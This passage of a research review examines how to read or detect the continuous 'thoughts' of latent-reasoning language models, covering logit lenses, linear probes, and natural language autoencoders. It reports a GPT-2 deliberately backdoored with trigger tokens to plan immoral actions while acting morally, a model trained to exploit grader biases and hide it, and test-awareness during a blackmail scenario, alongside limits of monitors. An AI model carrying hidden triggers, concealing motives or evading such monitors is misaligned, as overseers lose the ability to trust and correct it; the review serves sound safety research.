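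Suppose Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer, and the lens shows a 17. The program tests both 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10, because the question also contains a 10. Changing the 22 changes both sums by the same amount, so only changing the 5 or the 10 can tell them apart. The correct sum, 22 − 5, passed all three trials, and 5 + 22 − 10 passed one.

The program verified a full chain of steps for 93% of the problems that GPT-2 with Coconut answered correctly, when each step had to pass at least one of three trials. The share fell to 84% when each step had to pass two trials, and to 67% when it had to pass all three. For problems answered incorrectly, the share was up to 62 percentage points lower.

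This method is closer to a decoder than the search for known solutions, because it can find a sum that no researcher wrote down. But it can find only arithmetic, and it was tested on 460 problems chosen because their numbers were distinct and each fit in one token. Changing the question also shows only that the reading changes with the calculation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe call the steps a plausible hypothesis about how the model reached its answer, and don't claim that the model uses them.

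### Detecting immoral reasoning

The safety worry is about harmful thoughts, which arithmetic doesn't involve. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) deliberately built a model that has them. The training data, MoralChain, consist of 12,000 social situations, each with a moral and an immoral five-step chain of reasoning written by GPT-4o. Ramjee trained GPT-2 on these with Coconut's staged method, replacing each written step with two continuous thoughts.

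He also added two trigger tokens, T and O, to the prompts. In training, the written reasoning after T was immoral but the final action was moral. O alone changed nothing, but when both tokens were present, the reasoning and the action were immoral. GPT-4o then judged the model's actions in 1,000 new situations, with an accuracy of about 92%.

| Triggers | Reasoning in the training data | Moral actions in the test |
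|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2% |
| T | Immoral | 91.7% |
| O | Moral | 93.8% |
| T and O | Immoral | 12.4% |

This design makes it unnecessary to interpret the thoughts. Ramjee calls the model "armed" if adding O would make it act immorally, and anyone can test that by adding O. After T alone, the model is armed, but someone watching its actions would see almost nothing unusual.

The detector uses a separate linear probe for each of six thoughts. Ramjee trained the probes to distinguish T and O together from O alone, where the actions differ. He then tested them on T alone against no trigger, where the actions are nearly the same. The probes were right 89.4% of the time at the first thought, 71.2% at the fourth and 58.3% at the sixth, compared with 50% for guessing. Ramjee suggests that the model plans the immoral action early and suppresses it later, and recommends that monitors concentrate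 on the early thoughts.

A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to detect the token T rather than immoral reasoning, since T is present on one side and absent on the other in both the training pair and the test pair. Its accuracy may then fall because traces of the token fade as the thoughts go on. Ramjee chose the pairs so that the probe couldn't rely on O, but it could still rely on T. To settle this, one could train the model with a different token that also leads to immoral reasoning and test the old probe on that, or replace T with a meaningless token and see whether the probe flags it.

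The probe generalises to new social situations and to cases where the action reveals nothing. It is unknown whether it would work on another trigger, a larger model, CODI or misbehaviour that nobody planted, and Ramjee lists most of these as limitations. He also chose to run the model with six thoughts, although training had used up to ten, because six separated the four conditions most clearly.

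Even 89.4% accuracy would be too low for a monitor looking for something rare. If one prompt in 1,000 armed the model and the probe had equal false-positive and false-negative rates, it would raise about 106 false alarms for every prompt that armed the model.

### Detectors and decoders

Unlike a decoder, which is meant to reveal things nobody thought to look for, a detector tests for one thing chosen in advance. Ramjee's probe gives a single probability of immoral reasoning. It would give no sign that the model had misread the question or planned to deceive its developers, unless those thoughts resembled the immoral ones in its training data. To detect another danger, a researcher would have to collect examples of it and train another probe.

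The detector may still be the better choice for a known danger. It has a measurable error rate, runs in a single multiplication, and produces no fluent explanation that could mislead a monitor. It can also work on thoughts that have no short translation into words, because it doesn't translate them.

The logit lens works without a question, but it outputs only single tokens. An activation oracle can be asked any question, including an open-ended one. Karvonen and colleagues gave an oracle the difference between a model's activation vectors before and after fine-tuning, and asked it only to describe what was happening in the text. Its answers helped an automated auditor identify the topic of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. But a person still has to judge whether an answer describes the vector or only sounds plausible. Natural language autoencoders also describe a vector without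 a question, and they test the description by reconstructing the vector from it.

### Beyond small arithmetic models

Arithmetic suits these tools unusually well. An intermediate result such as 40 is usually one token, so the logit lens can show it. Researchers can calculate the right value and compare the reading with it. They can also change a number in the question and see whether the reading changes as expected. An intention to deceive has no single token or correct value, and no simple edit to the question would change it by a known amount.

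The models' training on written solutions probably also helps, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that their encouraging results may come from it. Aswal and colleagues provide some support for this, since their control model with placeholder tokens produced readable intermediate results more often than CODI did. Cywinski and colleagues expect that a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher that writes in words, might develop thoughts that the lens can't read.

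Results beyond short arithmetic problems are few and less encouraging:

- **Larger models.** When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved Coconut from GPT-2 to Llama, the share of problems with verified steps fell by up to 49 points. That may not mean that its thoughts are harder to read, because this model also relied on them least.
- **Longer chains.** Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, gave CODI problems in which each result feeds into the next calculation. As Dilgren and Wiegreffe summarise the findings, CODI stored the intermediate results of short chains but not the middle ones of longer chains, and calculated the last step only when it wrote the answer.
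- **Other architectures.** Dilgren and Wiegreffe also cite a study of a model that repeats its layers in place of producing extra thoughts. The logit lens became less meaningful as the number of repetitions grew.
- **Everyday questions.** *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) extends Coconut and CODI to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and includes CommonsenseQA among its tests. On that test, Cywinski and colleagues found no benefit from the thoughts in their smaller model, which would leave a reader little to explain.

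Activation oracles have worked on much larger models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but those models reason in text. In the work covered here, the least structured task on which researchers have read continuous thoughts is MoralChain, where they used a probe that returned a single number.

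## Describing a vector in words and rebuilding it from the description

An activation oracle needs training questions with known answers, but nobody has the answers for most of what a vector contains. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need them. It uses one language model to describe a vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from that description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, scaling up the idea of the arithmetic codebooks. They developed it at Anthropic, which has used it to audit its own models before release.

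### Two copies of one model

An NLA reads the vectors of a target model, which stays fixed. While the target processes a text, the program records the target's hidden vector h at one token and one layer, often about two thirds of the way up the model, and scales h to length 1.

The verbalizer is a language model with the same architecture as the target. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. The program replaces the placeholder's embedding with h multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.

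The reconstructor is another copy of the target, cut off at the layer that h came from. It receives the description but neither the vector nor the original text. A small learned step turns its last hidden vector into a guess ĥ. The loss is the average squared distance between the two vectors, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares it with the error of always guessing the average vector h̄:

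L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

If the average vector gives a squared error of 0.5 and the rebuilt vector gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. But the rebuilt vector's distance from the original is still √0.3, or about 55%, of the average vector's distance.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression: the program compares ĥ with h and follows the gradient. That gradient can't continue into the verbalizer, because the description consists of separate choices of tokens. The verbalizer therefore learns by reinforcement learning. For the open models, the program draws several descriptions of the same vector and gives each one the reward

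r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

It then raises the probability of the descriptions that scored above the group's average. A penalty on the KL divergence from the verbalizer's starting version helps keep the text readable. Neither the loss nor the penalty measures whether the description is true.

### Starting from Claude's summaries

Training fails if both networks start as plain copies of the target. The verbalizer has never received a vector from a later layer as input, so it writes nonsense. In some early runs, the FVE rose even as the text became garbled.

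Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore prepared both networks by training them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They cut passages of text at random points and asked Claude which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. One passage about arrests at the Korean court in 1519 broke off at "Annals of the Jos", and Claude noted that the next text had to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the vectors at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the vectors from the summaries.

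Claude received only the passage, so its summaries are guesses about what the target was computing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt steers Claude's answers and that this introduces unknown biases. The summaries alone bring the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6–0.8. Each doubling of the number of reinforcement learning steps adds about the same amount.

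For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on two machines with eight H100 processors each, or 576 processor-hours. Using the result also takes a lot of compute. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing the vector for every token of a 10,000-token transcript means writing 5 million tokens.

Chalnev independently developed a similar system for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. It starts from questions about vectors and the prediction of nearby tokens instead of Claude's summaries. When Chalnev rebuilt vectors from their descriptions, the original was the nearest of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev took this as a sign that the cycle of describing and rebuilding works, not that the descriptions are good. For example, in a problem where Alice gives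 apples to Bob, one description mentioned Sarah giving away marbles.

### What the descriptions contain

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in five settings where they knew something the vector should contain. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models they tried, Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but some gains were small. On a set of classification questions, the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%, so the preparation with summaries had already supplied most of that ability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all of these tests. The scores are useful for comparing NLAs, but they don't show that an NLA reveals anything a reader of the text would miss.

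Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, ran a harder test on NLAs they trained for three open models. They paired each text with a near twin for which the same question has a different answer. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" share a topic and almost every word, but differ on who lent the book. A second language model answered the question once from the text's own description and once from the twin's. Before reinforcement learning, the text's own description raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.6 to 1.1 nats more than the twin's did. Within a few hundred training steps the difference was 1.2 to 2.4 nats, which typically makes the correct answer 3 to 11 times as probable as with the twin's description. Training therefore adds information to the descriptions about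 the particular text, as well as its general topic.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

The descriptions also allow a causal intervention. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit several times.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited that description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the difference between them, Δ, gave a direction in which to push the model:

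h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The factor α sets the strength of the push. When the push was strong enough, applying it only at the line break removed "rabbit" from the completions and made "mouse" and "house" the most common rhymes. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

Replacing the vector outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, where earlier work had located the layer where the rhyme is planned.

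The push might have made the word "mouse" more probable everywhere, since the edited description contained it. A second experiment makes this explanation less likely. Opus 4.6 had a system prompt in which even numbers earned a reward. When the user asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token. The resulting push produced odd answers more often than a random push did, although the edit had not swapped "odd" and "even". However, the behaviour itself depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

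Both experiments are stronger evidence about the reconstructor than about the verbalizer. Someone could write one description about a rabbit and another about a mouse without seeing a vector, and the reconstructor might produce much the same direction from them. The experiments show that the model's behaviour depends on something the reconstructor can express. To show that the verbalizer read it from the vector, the researchers would have to compare its descriptions with ones written from the text alone.

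### Using NLAs in audits

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the answer began, in one case before the word "vodka", the first plausible clue. These descriptions led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data.

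Anthropic also tested NLAs in a controlled audit. It first trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which lists 52 preferences supposedly shared by the models that grade AI answers. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. The model picked up habits such as putting chocolate in recipes. An auditing agent, itself a language model, succeeded if it discovered the common motive behind these habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA and no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, and agents with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. The other tools included a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a vector down into a short list of learned features.

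Some of the NLA's descriptions named the invented study, although the NLA's own training text contained nothing about it. The verbalizer had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so the study was already in its weights. The description may have come from information about the study in the vector, or a hint of chocolate in the vector may have been enough for the verbalizer to produce the rest from its weights. Either would help an auditor, but only information about the study in the vector would show that the target was using the idea at that moment. The result also depended on the layer, since descriptions from an NLA trained two thirds of the way up the model mentioned individual preferences but not the idea of biased graders.

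Developers particularly want to know whether a model suspects it is being tested, because that suspicion may make it behave better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 random tokens from each answer and counted the answer as suspicious if any description mentioned a test. Anthropic reports such signs on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users. The rate also fell or stayed level when the researchers made test questions more realistic, as expected if the NLA detects suspicion.

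In one test, which gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the NLA descriptions showed fewer signs of suspicion than the model's own text. Most of the randomly chosen tokens were outside the passage where the model wrote down its suspicion, but even the descriptions of tokens next to that passage didn't mention the suspicion. NLA descriptions can therefore be incomplete in cases that matter for safety.

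### False details

NLA descriptions contain many confabulations, which are specific claims that are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split the descriptions for Opus 4.6 into claims and check each one against the original text. The text supported about 64% of claims about the general theme, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, one description of a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage never mentioned.

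The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models do worse. Lek and colleagues measured their usefulness and their errors separately:

| Target model | Classification questions answered correctly | True continuation chosen from ten | Claims the text doesn't support | Share of the description these claims take up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
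| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, a reader could pick the right continuation out of ten 98% of the time, even though over 90% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported. A wrong detail can still help identify the text if it is the right kind of detail. For example, a description that wrongly mentions Sarah and her marbles still suggests an arithmetic problem about a girl and some objects, and only one of the ten continuations may fit that.

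It is less clear whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose with the FVE on all three of their models. The latter's correlations, between 0.78 and 0.96, are for an index that gives half its weight to defects in the writing, so they are a less precise measure of the link to false claims than they appear. Both teams agree that training makes the writing worse.

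A user can apply two rough checks to the claims in a description. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are true more often than claims that appear once. Deleting a true claim also tends to damage the rebuilt vector more than deleting a false one, although this effect is too noisy to settle individual cases. Both patterns come from claims about the text, which a reader can verify by looking at the text, unlike claims about what the model intends.

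### Paraphrases and private codes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes like the one in CycleGAN's maps by rewriting the descriptions and measuring how much the FVE fell. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only a little, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening them to two or three sentences or removing contradictions lowered it much more, but those changes also remove information that anyone could read. They found little evidence of hidden codes, though they expect that enough training would produce one.

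As another safeguard, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores each description with an independent reconstructor as well as the one trained alongside the verbalizer. Two networks trained together can develop conventions that an independent reconstructor wouldn't share.

A paraphrase test can't detect codebook B. If "It is subtracting" stands for addition, then "It is taking one number from another" stands for addition too, because the paraphrase keeps the false meaning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the codebook argument about NLAs in general. An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B tested how far the argument holds in practice.

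### Starting from false descriptions

The experimenters used Anthropic's released code with a fifth of the usual documents and changed only what Claude wrote in the starting summaries. With ordinary summaries, their NLA reached an FVE of 0.70, slightly below the original's 0.75.

In the first test, every summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, in imitation of the Roman senator Cato. Qwen presumably has no such wish, so the sentence would show whether an NLA repeats Claude's opinions. Reinforcement learning removed it from all descriptions within the first 100 of 780 steps. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every vector wastes some of them. When Claude instead worked praise of Carthage into every point, 9% of descriptions still mentioned the city after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200.

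The experimenters then asked Claude for summaries that were related to the text but false. For a text about a South American textile craft, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. After training, another Claude model split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and scored how well each claim agreed with the text. The experimenters call the claims that agree with the text plausible, because a claim can be true of the text without being true of the model's computation.

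| | Ordinary summaries: FVE | Ordinary summaries: plausible claims | False summaries: FVE | False summaries: plausible claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 21% | 0.33 | 0.08% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 7.6% | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same FVE, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning also improved the ordinary version's reconstructions while cutting its share of plausible claims by nearly two thirds. For this model, a high FVE is very weak evidence that a description is true. Any truth in the descriptions comes mostly from the starting summaries, as expected from the codebooks.

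The experimenters offer two explanations. The first is that a few true words may be enough to rebuild the vector fairly well. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it was supposed to lie, and a third NLA, trained only on the part of each summary about that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The second is that the false claims may have followed a pattern. If Claude tends to tell one kind of falsehood about recipes and another about sport, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from the falsehood.

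The first explanation limits what the study shows. The experiment didn't produce a working code made entirely of false statements, because the quoted word was true and may have supplied most of the information used to rebuild the vector. The study also covers only one small and rather old model with little training data. The NLA for Opus 4.6 makes far more plausible claims despite a lower FVE of 0.61, so the problem may be smaller in larger models. That comparison again shows how poorly the FVE predicts truth. But the 7.6% isn't peculiar to this training run, since Lek and colleagues found support for only 7.4% of the claims that Anthropic's released NLA makes about the same model.

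### Rewarding something else

An obvious fix for a reward that doesn't measure truth is to add truth to it, and a researcher tried this on Qwen 3.6-27B in July 2026. With the standard recipe, about 90% of the specific claims in the descriptions had no support in the text. Replacing the names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the topics and styles but keeping those details lowered it by only 0.072. The reconstructor was therefore relying mainly on details that were mostly false.

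The new reward added a fact check, which measures the share of names and numbers in the description that occur in the original text. If a description mentions Jake and 17 but only Jake appears in the text, it scores 0.5. Over 800 further steps, the average score rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while the FVE barely changed, from 0.413 to 0.419. So false details are not necessary for a good rebuild, at least on this model. But the check counts only exact matches, so a verbalizer can score well by copying words from the text. The check also can't assess claims about what the model is computing.

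Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task itself, after finding a flaw in it that remains even with a perfect reconstructor. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2h·ĥ. If several vectors share a description and their average is μ, the lowest possible average loss is

2 − 2‖μ‖

A true but partial description of a vector can fail to reduce the loss. Suppose the vector is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" is true and removes half the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the loss is 2 with or without the description.

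Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the vector with random noise added, and the reconstructor uses the description to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the description "east or west" is enough to identify east, so the verbalizer gets credit for it. On all three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness, with a smaller rise in confabulation and fewer writing defects. It makes false claims less common but does not penalise them directly, because it still rewards only what helps to predict the vector.

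*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the source text from the vector instead of describing the vector freely, then has a separate, fixed language model answer questions about the reconstructed text. Compared with the best earlier method, it recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and up to 9.3 points more of the details. A person can inspect the reconstructed text, which makes errors easier to trace. But if the model drew a conclusion that never appeared in the source text, that conclusion would be hard to express this way.

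### Information that may not go into words

Some of what a vector contains may be impossible to put into words. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a model with a planted trigger that changes its behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger, even though other tools can detect it in the vectors. They don't know whether an NLA would find such information.

In July 2026, other Anthropic researchers estimated how much of a vector a model can readily put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a refinement of the logit lens called the J-lens. For each word in the vocabulary, the J-lens finds the direction that, averaged over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. Combinations of a few of these directions make up the J-space.

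The researchers recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's vectors for many concepts and split each one into a part inside the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part held a median of 6% to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of, say, a sport and name it, and swapped one sport's vector for another's while it ran. Swapping only the J-space part brought the new sport into the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping only the remainder, scaled to the same size. The small J-space part therefore has much more effect than the remainder on which concept the model reports.

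This need not limit an NLA to the same 6% or 7%, because a verbalizer has special training that the target lacks. In the experiment with the fact-checking reward, about 95% of the improvement in reconstruction during ordinary training came from outside the J-space. The descriptions evidently came to carry information that the model doesn't readily report. But they may carry it under false names, in which case a person reading them wouldn't learn what it is.

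The function of the verbalizable part may matter more to a safety monitor than its share of the variance. Suppressing the J-space left the model's writing fluent but impaired its more complex reasoning. If that holds generally, the reasoning a monitor most needs to read lies largely in the part that words can express. But these models learned to reason in text, and a model that passes vectors back to itself has less need to keep its reasoning close to words. The same measurement on Coconut or CODI would show whether their reasoning stays close to words anyway.

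### What continuous thoughts would require

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an NLA trained on continuous thoughts. Reinforcement learning itself is not an obstacle, because its reward depends only on the original vector and the rebuilt one. Vectors are also plentiful. Taking six thoughts for each problem in SIM-CoT's training set would give 2.3 million.

The starting summaries are harder to obtain. For an ordinary vector, Claude can summarise the text up to the vector's token, and that text differs from token to token. All six thoughts about a problem follow the same question, so Claude would write the same summary for each. The reconstructor would then learn to return the average of the six, losing the differences between them, which contain the reasoning. Summaries of the written solution steps would differ from thought to thought, but using them would rely on the same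 assumption as SIM-CoT's decoder, that the model solves the problem in the same way as the written solution.

A developer could instead train an NLA on the model's vectors for ordinary text, then continue training it on continuous thoughts without new summaries. Some evidence suggests this transfer could work. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that an NLA can read lightly fine-tuned versions of its target model without retraining. Reconstruction was noticeably worse only for the largest of four models. When they added and subtracted vectors to form word analogies, the NLA's descriptions mostly named the word that completes the analogy, so an NLA can describe some vectors that no single text produced. But a continuous thought may differ from ordinary vectors much more than these do. Coconut feeds the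 last layer's output back into the model, so it would probably be best to read the thought after it has passed through the same middle layers as a word would.

The FVE would need a different baseline too. The first thought may differ from the sixth in much the same way on every problem, and a description containing only "sixth thought" would then raise the FVE. Comparing the rebuilt vector with the average thought at that position, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe used as a replacement in their experiments, would remove this advantage. A continuous thought also has no last word for the verbalizer to quote, so the FVE would probably be lower, but it would depend more on what the model had worked out.

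Numbers are a particular concern because they are the main content researchers have found in continuous thoughts so far. Chalnev took vectors from Qwen3-8B at the end of unfinished sums such as "4 * 7 =". The descriptions contained the right answer for 46% of 50 sums with one-digit answers and for none of 50 sums with two-digit answers. A linear probe recovered the first digit of the two-digit answers every time, so the vectors contained information that the descriptions missed. A verbalizer, like SIM-CoT's decoder, could also make the opposite error by doing a calculation that the model had not done.

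Confabulations would also be harder to detect. A reader can check many of the claims in a description of an ordinary vector against the text, but can check a description of a thought only where it makes claims about the question. Looking for claims that repeat would help less than it does for text, because a correct intermediate result may appear in just one thought, as the 8 and the 16 did in Cywinski and colleagues' CODI model.

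The closest attempt so far seems to be the work on an activation oracle for CODI's thoughts described in a blog post on iter.ca. The author says the training data is the hardest part. The author would prefer a model that reasons about tasks in ordinary language, where scheming is a meaningful possibility, but found no latent reasoning model that does well on a wide range of tasks. The best one the author knew of was a CODI model built on the 1-billion-parameter Llama, whose reasoning is a series of mathematical operations.

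## Testing whether a decoded thought is faithful

Suppose a language model works out (3 + 4) × 5 − 6 in continuous thoughts and answers 29, and a decoder reads "7" from one of the thoughts. Since 3 + 4 is 7, this looks like a step of the calculation. But the model may never have used the 7, or the decoder may have done the addition itself. Researchers have four tests for telling these possibilities apart:

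1. Remove the thought, or replace it with an average thought from other problems. If the model still answers 29, it didn't need anything specific to this problem from that vector, and even a correct reading of it explains little about the answer.
2. Look for the same reading in a control model that lacks the supposed mechanism, such as one that receives a fixed placeholder token in place of its own hidden vector. If the 7 appears there too, it isn't evidence that the model passes results from one thought to the next.
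3. Give a second decoder only the text of the problem. If it writes "7" just as often, the first decoder may have got the 7 from the problem and its own knowledge of arithmetic.
4. Change the vector in the way the reading suggests, and check whether the answer changes to match.

Changing the vector is the only test of the specific claim that the model uses a 7, but it takes the most work, so it makes sense to try the easier tests first.

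### Swapping a 7 for an 8

To make the change, a researcher runs the model on another problem in which the same step gives 8, such as (6 + 2) × 9 − 1, and records the thought at the same position. The researcher then reruns the original problem with the recorded thought in place of the one decoded as "7".

| New answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 34 | The model took the 8 from the thought, since 8 × 5 − 6 = 34 |
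| 29 | The 7 was decodable, but the model didn't use it |
| 71 | The thought also carried the other problem's answer |
| Any other number | The swap confused the model |

If the answer is 29, the model may have recomputed 3 + 4 from the question, so a further check is needed. Cywinski and colleagues avoided this problem by blurring the numbers in the question. Another useful check is to swap in a thought from (5 + 2) × 4 − 3, which should also represent 7 and leave the answer at 29. If that swap changes the answer too, the 34 is less convincing evidence that the decoded thought is faithful.

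*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires similar comparisons when researchers edit a world model. The edit's effect has to differ from that of no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target.

A result on one problem is weak evidence, so researchers repeat the swap on many problems and count how often the answer changes to the predicted number, as Cywinski and colleagues did with CODI.

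### Removing a thought without breaking the model

The result of a removal test can depend on how the researcher removes the thought. Kshirsagar compared six conditions on his chess model, before and after reinforcement learning. The model replaced the first two sections of a five-section analysis, on king safety and checks, with four thoughts, but still wrote out the other three sections before naming a move. The table gives the share of legal moves in 100 positions.

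| What the model received in place of its thoughts | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Its own thoughts, unchanged | 48% | 58% |
| One average thought from 30 other boards | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of the same length | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing, which shortens the sequence | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Vectors of zeros | 1% | 9% |

(The 58% differs from the 61% reported earlier for the same model because of small numerical differences between runs.)

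Replacing the thoughts with zeros evidently broke the model for some reason other than the loss of information. An average thought also contains nothing about the board, yet it did no harm, and the model never receives a vector of zeros in training. A researcher who had tried only the zeros would have concluded that the model depends on its thoughts.

With 100 positions, chance can move these figures by several points, so Kshirsagar repeated the tests on the later model with 1,000. Removing the thoughts caused a small but statistically reliable drop in performance, while replacing them with the average thought or random vectors still made no measurable difference. He concludes that latent reasoning helped mainly by shaping the model's weights during training, and that reinforcement learning made the model more robust to disturbance without making it rely on what the thoughts contain.

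This is good evidence that this model's legal play doesn't depend on the content of its thoughts, but weaker evidence about latent reasoning in general. Three of the five sections remained in words, so the model could have reasoned there instead. It also found the best move only 9% to 10% of the time, about as often as a player choosing legal moves at random, so its thoughts may not have contained much reasoning.

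In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped latent thoughts between questions. They used Coconut's method to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to use five latent thoughts, and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Accuracy was 60.9% with each question's own thoughts and 61.0% with thoughts from other questions. When they swapped written reasoning in the same way, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. They conclude that Coconut's thoughts are uninterpretable placeholders.

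The thoughts had some influence, since exchanging them changed 17.9% of the answers, compared with 52.8% for written reasoning. Accuracy stayed level because about as many answers became right as became wrong. The comparison with written reasoning isn't quite even, because a written argument from another question usually favours a particular option and can bias the model towards it, even if the argument is irrelevant to the current question.

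In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the training questions so that about 75% of the correct answers were option C. When the Coconut model got a question wrong after this training, it picked C about 70% of the time, up from about 30% with balanced training. This shows that the model had learned a shortcut, but not what its thoughts contained, because a model could learn to favour C whatever its thoughts contain.

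### A control model with placeholders

Aswal and colleagues trained a control model with placeholder tokens and the same training stages as Coconut. It reproduced both the search-like pattern on ProsQA and the readable intermediate results on GSM8K. Even a GPT-2 trained only on written reasoning showed some of CODI's alternation between meaningful and meaningless readings when the researchers forced it to process thought positions.

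A placeholder is the same for every problem, but the vectors the model computes above it differ because each layer can draw on the question. The model can add 3 and 4 at a placeholder, and the logit lens will show a 7. That 7 reflects a real computation, but the model didn't need a continuous thought to perform it.

Aswal and colleagues also removed the thoughts or placeholders when they tested each model. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

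| Model | GPT-2, complete | GPT-2, thoughts removed | Llama 1B, complete | Llama 1B, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control with placeholders | 26.4% | 21.4% | 26.8% | 3.9% |
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 12.1% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 30.8% | 39.1% | 51.7% | 49.4% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 44.6% | 23.5% |

On Llama, the control's score fell 22.9 points even though it had no continuous thoughts. A drop after removal is therefore poor evidence that a model needs the content of its thoughts. The model may need the extra positions for computation, or it may be unused to answering without them. The second cause probably explains some of Coconut's drop on GPT-2, because a GPT-2 that Hao and colleagues trained to answer without any reasoning scored 16.5%, well above Coconut's 7.7%.

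The oddest result is in the third row, where Coconut sometimes trained on examples from other stages and GPT-2 scored higher without its thoughts. Those other stages include written steps, so the model may have gone back to writing out its reasoning when its thoughts were removed. The scores without thoughts are close to those of models trained on written reasoning, which were 41.9% for GPT-2 and 53.3% for Llama.

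On ProsQA, removing the thoughts made almost no difference to any model except the mixed version of GPT-2, which fell from 96.0% to 91.8%.

### A decoder that sees only the question

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests two tools that put vectors into words. One is a language model trained on LatentQA, the forerunner of activation oracles. The other, Patchscopes, inserts a vector into an ordinary model while it processes a prompt, and needs no training when the vector comes from that same model. The paper compares both tools with a baseline, an ordinary copy of the same model that receives the original text and the question but no vector.

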